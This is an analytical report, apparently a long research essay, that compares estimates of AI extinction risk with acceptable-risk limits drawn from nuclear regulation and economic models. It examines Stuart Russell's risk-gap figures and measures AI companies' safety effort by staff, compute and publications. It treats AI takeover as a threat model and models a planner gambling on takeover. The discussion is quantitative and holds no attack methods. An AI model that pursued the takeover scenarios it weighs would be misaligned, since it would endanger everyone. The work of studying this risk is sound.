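Neither method considers the benefits people would get in return for the risk. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who had set a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it can miss benefits such as scientific discoveries.

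Growiec and Prettner instead imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and has to choose between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, humanity either goes extinct immediately, with probability p, or enjoys growth of 30% a year under AI that shares its goals. If W is the total welfare in each future and extinction counts as zero, the planner accepts the gamble as long as p is below

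p = 1 − W(without takeover) ÷ W(with successful takeover)

Welfare adds up the benefit people get from consumption in every future year, with a discount of 3% a year. The benefit from consuming C, measured in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

The number θ is the degree of risk aversion. A higher θ means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. With the baseline value of 1.5, u can never exceed 2 even if consumption is infinite. People in the model are already so close to this ceiling that unlimited wealth would add less than half a per cent to their yearly benefit, whereas extinction would take all of it away. The planner therefore accepts a one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

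Changing the growth rate under AI from 5% to 40% raises the limit only from 0.11% to 0.30%. Risk aversion has a much larger effect, and so does the assumed ratio of present consumption to subsistence. Working backwards from the published results gives a ratio of about 47,000, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of what a person needs to survive. The last column below repeats the calculation with an illustrative ratio of 50.

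| Risk aversion (θ) | Published limit | Limit if people now consume 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 1.1% |

With the lower starting point, the baseline limit is 31 times looser, because people have more to gain from getting richer. The recalculated limits span a factor of about 60, compared with nearly 40,000 for the published ones. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the planner would tolerate almost no risk at realistic levels of risk aversion therefore depends heavily on how rich they assume people already are.

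At the baseline discount rate of 3% a year, welfare more than 196 years after the takeover makes up only about 0.28% of the total. The planner would therefore accept certain extinction 196 or more years after the takeover in exchange for faster growth now. Anyone who thinks this is a terrible bargain also has reason to hesitate to use the 0.28% limit, since it comes from the same discounting.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that keeps rising as consumption grows, which makes eventual extinction certain. They report that the baseline planner never accepts this risk, although their results leave an exception for cases where the link between consumption and risk is extremely weak. If the danger instead levels off, the planner accepts a ceiling of about one in 11,000 per year.

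Charles Jones found a higher acceptable risk in a 2024 model in which AI also cures diseases and makes people live longer. Extra money is worth less the richer someone is, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year, discount the future by another 1% a year, and get the same benefit from each year of life. Their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) = 66.7 years, and they should accept an extinction risk of up to 25% (1 − 50 ÷ 66.7), even if AI doesn't make them any richer.

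Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive. They reply that AI could also create new dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that the extinction risks it might remove are tiny compared with the one it would bring. The second reply doesn't address Jones's argument, because medical progress would prevent ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which are thousands of times more likely than natural extinction. A better objection is that the calculation counts only people who are alive to enjoy the longer lives. If the planner also cares about everyone who would be born later, extinction is a much greater loss.

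### The limits on one scale

The next table converts the main limits to a total over 50 years. It treats each one-off risk as happening within that period.

| Basis | Limit as stated | Total over 50 years | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100 billion per year | 0.00000005% | 0.001 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million per year | 0.00005% | 1 |
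| NRC goal for a neighbour's early death | 1 in 2 million per year | 0.0025% | 50 |
| NRC guideline for a large release | 1 in 1 million per year | 0.005% | 100 |
| Natural extinction, if humanity can expect a million years | 1 in 1 million per year | 0.005% | 100 |
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | 0.28% once | 0.28% | 5,600 |
| NRC goal for core damage | 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Growiec and Prettner, 50 times subsistence | 8.8% once | 8.8% | 176,000 |
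| Halved death rate, as in the example above | 25% once | 25% | 500,000 |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | 45% once | 45% | 900,000 |

Even without the Swiss figure, the limits span almost six orders of magnitude, about as much as the reviewers' estimates of Carlsmith's chain. The table puts the limits on the same period, but they still apply to different events, such as damage to a reactor core and the end of humanity. The comparison also depends on the choice of 50 years. Over ten years, Russell's limit adds up to only 0.00001%, and the baseline 0.28% is 28,000 times looser instead of 5,600.

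### When everyone is at risk

An extinction risk of one in a million per year would give each person the same chance of death that many regulators already allow for an individual. If those regulators cared only about each person's chance of dying, they could accept that risk. Russell's limit is 100 times stricter, so anyone who prefers it needs a reason for the difference.

One reason is that some regulators already treat a single large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year divided by N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely. The limit is one in a billion per year for 1,000 deaths and about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year for eight billion. Nobody could ever show that a technology met a limit that small, so the Dutch rule supports a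 stricter limit for extinction but isn't a practical way to calculate one.

Extinction also leaves nobody to learn from it, whereas the NRC began work on its safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and reconsidered how it treats economic damage after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Growiec and Prettner think humanity should be more careful with its survival than individuals are with theirs, because when individuals die, others survive and have children. These are good reasons for a stricter limit on extinction risk than on the risk of individual deaths. How much stricter depends mainly on the weight given to future generations, and a factor of 100 is no easier to derive than a factor of ten or 10,000.

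### Consent and the cost of waiting

Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. But drivers benefit from their own trips and can choose not to drive, whereas nobody can opt out of extinction by AI. No company could get the consent of eight billion people, let alone those not yet born.

The practical substitute is to let public bodies decide. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits, because most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the companies. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide instead, and write that these people seem unusually willing to gamble with humanity's survival. In the model, replacing the baseline planner with one whose θ is 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%. The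 choice of decision-maker can therefore change the acceptable risk more than anything the decision-maker learns about the technology.

Not building AI also has risks, and nuclear regulation offers a precedent for counting the risks of going without a technology. One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. In 1980, advisers drafting the first version of these goals estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output.

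For AI, the realistic alternative is often to build it later and more safely, so the downside of caution is what people lose during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million preventable deaths. An extra extinction risk of 0.075 percentage points would cause the same number of expected deaths among people now alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that, and a smaller reduction would be enough if we also count future generations.

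The risk of not building AI should count once, when the limit on acceptable risk is set. Koessler and colleagues point out that benefits belong in that decision. A company that later exceeds the limit shouldn't be able to justify doing so by citing the same benefits again.

### What AI companies and rules use

AI companies mostly avoid stating an acceptable probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a system needs extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published such frameworks in 2023 and 2024. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define it by a model's capabilities instead of a probability.

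European rules also leave companies room to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that threshold measures the size of the training run, not the acceptable level of risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models asks signatories to set and justify their own criteria for accepting serious risks. Signatories normally base these criteria on tiers of model capability and can choose to add risk estimates.

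The same capability can pose very different levels of risk. Suppose a model would raise a terrorist group's chance of making a biological weapon by 0.1 percentage points. If ten groups a year try and all of them can use the model, the model adds about one successful attempt per century. If only one group a year tries and safeguards stop 99% of misuse, the model adds about one per 100,000 years. A threshold based only on capability would be the same in both cases.

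Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to set numerical limits on risk as well. A company would decide what probability of a given harm is too high, then map how its models could cause that harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on capabilities, which are much easier to measure than risk. They don't propose a particular number for AI, and they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They also warn that a strict numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. The NRC gives its safety goals a similarly limited role, even though it has far more experience with reactors than anyone has with advanced AI.

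Many companies also judge marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use inconsistent baselines, some of which involve human performance. If the baseline includes every model that competitors have already released, small increases can add up. Five companies could each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and all would pass a marginal limit of 0.2, but total risk would rise by 0.5. Koessler and colleagues see a worse possibility if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, since each company could then justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be reckless.

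## Dividing the estimated risk by the acceptable risk

The risk gap is the estimated risk divided by the acceptable risk. The calculation is easy to get wrong because many estimates cover decades while many limits cover one year. Stuart Russell's argument is a prominent example of this calculation, and his answers range from 100,000 to 50 million.

### Russell's argument

Russell gave a careful version of this comparison in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to PC Gamer, he was asked whether science offers any reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. He gave no percentage of his own, but said that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year, and that nothing company heads and other experts say gives any reason to think the risk is near that level. He didn't vouch for their estimates either.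 For instance, he said he had no idea where the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25% came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess.

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index, a scorecard of eight companies, along with a statement in which Russell compared the same limit to reactor requirements. Cumming quotes the full statement, in which Russell adds that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to the Index in Davies's *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Both described their safety research and frameworks, but neither gave a probability.

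Russell wants developers to prove that the risk is below the limit before they release a system, so the argument doesn't depend on the leaders' estimates being accurate. A chief executive's guess of 10% matters mainly as a sign that no such proof exists. An opponent who thinks 10% is far too high would still have to supply the proof.

No court has examined the numbers. OpenAI tried to keep Russell's testimony out of the trial as "dystopian", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. Yet Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When the trial turned to extinction, the judge cut the debate short, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*.

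### Which inputs give which answer

The next table divides the inputs Russell has given on different occasions and compares the results with the gaps he stated.

| Occasion | Estimated risk | Limit | Result of the division | Gap Russell stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 | 1 in 100 million per year | 10–33 million | None |
| Munich, 2026 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
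| New Delhi, 2026 | 10–20% (companies), 60–70% (some engineers) | 1 in 10 million per year | 1–7 million | "10 to 50 million" |

The figures in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) are inconsistent. With the reported limit of one in ten million, a gap of 10 million requires a probability of 100%, and a gap of 50 million requires 500%. Probabilities of 10% to 50% and the usual limit of one in 100 million would give a gap of 10 million to 50 million. Russell may have mentioned one limit and calculated with the other, or Mint may have left out a step.

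Part of the confusion comes from the nuclear comparison, which varies. In Munich, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*, Russell cited an accepted meltdown risk of one in a million per year. In New Delhi, he said European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million, and the Index statement describes one in 100 million as in line with reactor requirements. Dividing 10% by these three numbers gives 100,000, one million and ten million.

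*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for AI, cites an international engineering standard that classes failures as "incredible" if their probability is below one in ten million. That threshold matches the New Delhi number, but it defines a category of very rare failures, not a limit for European reactors.

In a newspaper interview, Russell put the gap at only 100,000 to a million. Dividing 10% by the first two nuclear figures gives that range. So does keeping the limit of one in 100 million and using an annual risk of 0.1% to 1%, which is roughly equivalent to a total risk of 1% to 10% over a decade. The second calculation would be better, but we can't tell from the range alone which one he used.

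In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell also said that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be zero. The estimated risk can't be divided by zero, and any technology with the slightest chance of causing extinction would fail the test. A limit of zero reflects how bad extinction would be, but it can't distinguish a risk of 10% from a risk of one in a trillion.

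### "If they succeed"

The leaders' estimates assume that their companies succeed, a condition the ratio usually leaves out. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell says that company heads put the chance of extinction at 10% to 50% "if they succeed in their project". He told Handelsblatt much the same, and said his gut feeling was about a 25% chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI will arrive before the investment bubble bursts. If we assume that a burst bubble would end the attempt, the unconditional risk is a quarter of the leaders' figures, or 2.5% to 12.5%.

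A regulator deciding whether a company may switch on a finished system needs the conditional figure, because the company has already built the system. Russell has this decision in mind when he asks for proof before release. Someone describing how much danger the world is in today needs the unconditional figure, which makes the gap about four times smaller.

Russell also applies the limit of one in 100 million to different events, extinction in the testimony and loss of control in the Index. People could survive a loss of control, so the second limit is stricter. If extinction would happen mainly through loss of control, dividing a leader's estimate of extinction risk by a limit on loss of control understates the gap.

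### Converting a total into an annual risk

Rearranging the earlier formula for cumulative probability gives the constant annual risk that adds up to a total risk P over T years:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years works out to 1.05% a year, about 1.05 million times Russell's limit. Dividing the original 10% by the same limit gives ten million, which would be right only if the risk were 10% every year. A 10% annual risk adds up to 65% over a decade and 99.5% over 50 years, far more than most of the leaders Russell quotes have claimed.

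The next table repeats the calculation for estimates from earlier sections. The fourth column divides the total by the annual limit without conversion. The last column uses Growiec and Prettner's one-off limit of 0.28%, which needs no conversion because it already covers the whole risk.

| Estimate | Average annual risk | Gap (limit of 1 in 100 million per year) | Gap without the conversion | Gap (one-off limit of 0.28%) |
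|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 10% | 10 million | – | – |
| 10% over 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 1.05 million | 10 million | 36 |
| 25% over 50 years | 0.57% | 570,000 | 25 million | 89 |
| 5.1% over 49 years (Carlsmith) | 0.11% | 107,000 | 5.1 million | 18 |
| 3% over 78 years (AI experts, 2022) | 0.039% | 39,000 | 3 million | 11 |
| 0.38% over 78 years (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.0049% | 4,900 | 380,000 | 1.4 |
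| 0.00002% over 49 years (Thorstad) | 0.0000004% | 0.4 | 20 | 0.00007 |

For small risks, skipping the conversion to an annual rate multiplies the gap by about the number of years in the period. The error is therefore largest for long-range forecasts, which tend to be the careful ones that state an end date. It can also reverse the conclusion. Thorstad's estimate is within Russell's limit, but without the conversion it appears 20 times too high.

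The formula requires a time period. Neither Acemoglu's 25% in Russell's testimony nor Amodei's 25% has one, so the 50 years in the third row are an assumption. If the period were ten years, the gap would be 2.8 million, about five times larger.

An author can also convert the limit instead of the estimate. One in 100 million per year adds up to 0.00005% over 50 years, and dividing 25% by that gives 500,000 instead of 570,000. The two methods give nearly the same result for small risks but differ more for large ones, so an author should say which one they used.

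### When the risk is uneven

The formula spreads the risk evenly over time, but hardly anyone believes that the danger from AI is constant. According to Financial Express, Hubinger thinks the risk from today's models is low, so most of his 10% must fall later in the decade. If all of it fell in a single year, the risk that year would be 10%, and a gap of ten million would be correct for that year.

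However the risk is spread across the years, the risk in the worst year is at least the constant annual rate and at most the risk for the whole period. For Hubinger's 10%, the gap in the worst year is therefore between 1.05 million and ten million. For Thorstad's estimate, it is between 0.4 and 20, so even that risk stays within Russell's limit every year only if it is spread fairly evenly.

So Russell's factor of ten million is defensible if he means the year in which a company switches on a superintelligent system, and if the outcome becomes clear almost at once. He may well mean that, but in his interview with NDTV he also describes a slow route, in which people hand over more and more of civilisation to machines and gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. The lower bound is much closer to the truth for that route.

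The one-off limit avoids the problem of timing, but it should be compared with the chance of extinction given an AI takeover, because Growiec and Prettner's planner is deciding whether to accept one. The leaders' conditional figures of 10% to 50% are fairly close to that and give gaps of 36 to 179. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the tournament forecasts include the chance that nobody builds AI capable of a takeover, so their gaps in the last column are too low.

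### How much each input contributes

Counting in orders of magnitude lets us trace a disagreement about the gap to its sources. Suppose one person divides an estimated risk of 10% by an acceptable risk of one in 100 million and gets ten million. Another divides the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by an acceptable risk of 0.28% and gets 1.4. Their answers are 6.9 orders of magnitude apart.

Replacing 10% with 0.38% accounts for 1.4 of those orders of magnitude. Another 1.9 come from matching the periods, since a limit of one in 100 million per year adds up to 78 times as much over 78 years. The remaining 3.6 come from replacing that total with the one-off limit. The two people's disagreement about how dangerous AI is explains only a fifth of the difference between their answers, less than the first person's failure to match the periods does.

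With the units corrected, the split depends on how extreme the inputs are. The strictest limit proposed so far seems to come from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which compares accepted risks of global disaster with British policy on nuclear waste. The British radiation board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a waste site until it was below one in a million per year for the people most exposed. The paper interprets this as a refusal to accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. For the same number of expected deaths, the limit for killing all eight billion people would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The paper concludes that the limit should be far below 10⁻¹⁵, because society should be especially averse to the largest disasters.

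Hubinger's 10% would exceed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year by a factor of ten trillion. But extrapolating from five people to everyone is questionable. The British rule limits the risk to each exposed person, so it would allow the same one in a million per year for extinction.

The next table shows how much of the variation comes from the estimated risk and how much from the acceptable risk. It starts with estimates between the superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10%, and with limits between Russell's and the one-off 0.28% spread over 50 years. It then adds the extreme values.

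| Inputs | Orders of magnitude from the estimates | Orders of magnitude from the limits | Share from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ranges | 2.3 | 3.7 | 38% |
| With Thorstad's estimate | 6.4 | 3.7 | 63% |
| With the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.3 | 10.7 | 18% |
| With both | 6.4 | 10.7 | 37% |

In three of the four cases, the limit on acceptable risk contributes more to the spread than the risk estimates do. Better forecasting can't reduce that part of the spread, because people choose a limit partly by deciding how much they value future generations and the benefits of AI. The estimates contribute more only with Thorstad's very low figure, and people have little basis for choosing between probabilities that small.

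### A gap of a million is not a million times the work

An annual risk of 1% is a million times a risk of one in 100 million, but that ratio doesn't determine how much it would cost to close the gap. Six independent safeguards that each reduce the risk tenfold would close it. Their total cost would be six times that of the first safeguard if they all cost the same, but 111,111 times if each cost ten times as much as the one before.

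Some measures reduce the risk without any more research. Gowers writes about Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who set up an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Even Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. A treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligence could close most of the gap for as long as it held, almost regardless of the number of safety researchers.

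The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much a project is worth. Halving a 10% risk of extinction saves 400 million lives in expectation, but it closes only 0.3 of the seven orders of magnitude between 10% and one in 100 million. Reducing the risk from one in a million to one in 100 million closes two orders of magnitude and saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. A funder who ranked projects by the orders of magnitude they closed would choose the second project over one that saves 50,000 times as many lives.

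### What survives the uncertainty

The best argument for using the ratio is that its exact value often doesn't matter. Russell's limit requires the total risk over ten years to be below 0.00001%. Even if the superforecasters overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be about five times Russell's limit. If the limit were one in a million per year, which is 100 times looser than Russell's, the superforecasters' estimate would be 49 times the limit and Hubinger's would be more than 10,000 times the limit.

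Thorstad's estimate is the only one in the table that meets Russell's limit, and only if we treat the reasoning behind it as almost certainly sound. In the earlier examples, allowing for a flaw in that reasoning raised the total risk to between 0.001% and 0.5%, or 20 to 10,000 times the limit. So even someone who doubts every published probability can conclude that nobody has shown AI to be safe enough by this standard.

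The conclusion is much less secure under a different kind of limit, such as the one from Growiec and Prettner's model. With a starting income of 50 times subsistence, the model allows a one-off risk of 8.8%, and Hubinger's 10% is only 1.1 times that. If AI would halve the death rate, the limit rises to 25%, well above Hubinger's estimate. So the ratio is persuasive to people who would judge AI as they judge a reactor or an asteroid, but not to someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and counts only the people now alive.

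Russell has a partial answer to that person. He told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI, citing protein-folding models, which are specialised systems. Only the benefits that people can't get more safely should count towards the limit. Suppose specialised AI alone could reduce the death rate from 1% to 0.6% a year, and AGI would reduce it to 0.5%. With the same discount rate as before, remaining life is worth 62.5 years without AGI and 66.7 years with it. The acceptable risk then falls from 25% to about 6%, so an estimate of 10% is over the limit again.

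## Measuring current safety effort

People measure the work going into closing a risk gap separately from the gap itself, by counting staff, computing power, papers or money. The next table gives recent figures. Its ratios of capability to safety effort count all non-safety work as capability work, so they are somewhat too high.

| What people count | Safety share | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at four leading AI companies, March 2026 | 3.4% | 28 to 1 |
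| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| English-language AI papers, 2018–2023 | 2% | 49 to 1 |
| Papers at leading machine-learning conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | 11 to 1 |
| Money worldwide, in one widely used form | 0.02–0.1% | 1,000–6,000 to 1 |

The ratios for staff, computing and papers are within a factor of five of each other, while the ratio for money is at least 20 times higher than any of them. A company that gives safety 3% of its jobs and 6% of its research computing is unlikely to give it only a thousandth of its money. Most of the discrepancy comes from what people count on each side of the ratio.

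### What counts as safety work

There is no agreed definition of safety work. Anthropic's figure for the computing power used on safety covers alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Its count of safety staff also includes people who work on security or try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. The broadest counts of safety papers include research on fairness and gender bias.

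The hardest projects to classify are those that make a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and also make it a better product. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing power as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally.

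Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They want to slow AI development by limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities, and a company facing such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel capability projects as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think it is better to misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then companies could not use their remaining computing to improve safety.

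A strict rule that counts only pure safety work as safety makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it gives a biased estimate of effort. Suppose a company spends 4% of its research budget purely on safety, 86% purely on capability and 10% on work that serves both. The ratio of capability to safety spending is 24 to 1 if the shared work counts as capability, about 10 to 1 if it is split evenly, and about 6 to 1 if it all counts as safety, which is about a fourfold range.

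### People

The count of 373 safety staff first appeared in March 2026, in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give staff numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. According to Mint, the firm counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

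The method misses people whose public profiles don't mention safety, and it includes some who may do little to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own, and xAI didn't respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risk.

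The objection is plausible because a headcount can miss part-time safety work. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they contribute 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but a search for safety staff might find none of them. Adding those 100 to the 373 would lower the effort ratio from 28 to 22. If Glass.ai found only half of the full-time safety staff, the ratio would be 14, and if only half of the people it found work on safety, it would be 58. The companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their own counts and definitions.

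Staff totals also go out of date quickly. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Dividing the 119 safety staff from March by that total gives a meaningless 2.2%, because Anthropic has probably hired more safety staff since then too.

Stephen McAleese's 2025 estimate covers the whole field instead of a few companies. He listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and 45 that do non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy. He looked at their websites, staff pages and publications, then made an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in each. The rounded totals were 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, for a total of 1,100. His estimate for 2022 was 400, but some of the increase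 comes from organisations he had previously missed.

Readers soon found errors. The list included one organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. It showed 10 FTEs for a research centre at Berkeley, while someone who works there put the number of technical FTEs at about 18. It also left out many Chinese groups and most university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. But it included 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI. McAleese agreed that the total measures the number of people at AI safety organisations, which is smaller than the number working on AI safety.

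The two counts differ even for the same company. McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, about a third of Glass.ai's 119. The counts were made about six months apart, but definitions probably matter more, since McAleese looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Combining the two sources creates a worse mismatch. Dividing the four companies' 11,000 employees by McAleese's 1,100 safety workers gives 10 to 1, but this compares all staff at four companies with safety workers worldwide, nearly half of whom do no technical research.

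### Computing power

Computing power ("compute") is easier to measure than how thousands of employees spend their time. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

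About 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%, though Soni reports that the company's model Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

Some press reports misread both numbers. The figures are shares of Anthropic's research computing, not all its computing, and they cover research rather than the monitoring of AI systems in use. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources "went toward safety monitoring". The 12% is the share of AI-led projects' computing that went to safety, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of research computing that those projects used.

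The 6% average includes the 12%, so safety's share of the remaining research was below 6%. For example, if AI-led projects used a fifth of all research computing, safety's share of the rest was 4.5%. Quoting a range of "6 to 12%" therefore overstates the company's effort.

A single week is also a small sample. If the company had started a large training run that doubled its capability computing that week, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to about 3%, even with no cut in safety computing. Anthropic also cautions, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less computing than training the largest models. A small share of computing can therefore go with a much larger share of researchers' time.

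Dean and Larsen suggest what a fuller disclosure might look like. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, 21% for serving customers and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, while 7% is idle. The ratio of capability to safety effort is 16 to 1 if only the other research counts as safety, and 8 to 1 if the classifiers count too. They propose that an outside auditor check the figures and that the company describe a random sample of around 30 projects it classified as non-capability work.

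The audit would have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the possible error is larger than the 4% in the example. An auditor could then confirm that most of a company's computing goes to capability research, but not that any goes to safety research.

### Pledges and proposed minimums

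In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured up to then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The pledge is often remembered more broadly, as a promise to use 20% of OpenAI's computing for safety.

The words "up to then" matter because OpenAI's computing grew so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge applied to the chips running in 2023, it came to about 20,000, which would be 5% of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. (The pledge would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.) So OpenAI could have kept its promise and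 still had a smaller safety share than Anthropic reported. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work within a year.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend much more, at least a third of their AI research budgets, on safety and ethical use. This means an effort ratio of at most 2 to 1. They define this work broadly to include making AI development more inclusive, evaluating models for dangerous abilities, and building society's defences against misuse.

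Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing, so it is not directly comparable with that third of a research budget, which also pays for salaries. Suppose a company spends 70% of its research budget on computing and 30% on staff, and devotes 6% of the computing and 20% of the staff spending to safety. Safety then gets 10.2% of the budget. If all the staff switched to safety but safety's share of computing stayed at 6%, safety would get 34.2% of the budget, just over a third. A company that spends most of its research budget on computing would therefore, in practice, have to move computing as well as people to reach a third.

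Gan's own model of an AI company starts with 50% of computing going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, which makes the effort ratio 10 to 1. Anyone setting a minimum share for safety has to specify what it is a share of, since 5% of all the company's computing is 9% of its research computing. Extra computing for safety could come from capability research or from customers. Moving another 5% of the total from customers to safety would halve the effort ratio to 5 to 1 without slowing capability research.

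### Publications

Bengio and colleagues also write that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The middle of this range matches an estimate by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but AI research as a whole grew so much that safety's share was still about 2%.

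ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO attributes 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, to the United States, so the total must be about 56,000.

These numbers depend on a model that classifies articles as about safety or not. Researchers at ETO wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues. They kept each rule that was right about at least 74% of the articles it flagged, and used these rules to label a large set of examples. They then trained the model on those imperfect labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their database.

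Small classification errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. If 1% of AI papers were about safety, a classifier that found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other papers would put the share at about 2%, twice the true figure. ETO acknowledges that its classifier sometimes flags articles wrongly and treats its totals as estimates.

The definition is also very broad. Semafor reports that the Georgetown researchers deliberately included risks other than existential ones. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety papers includes Robert Bosch, a German car-parts maker, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two publish much of their research as blog posts, which a database of academic articles can easily miss.

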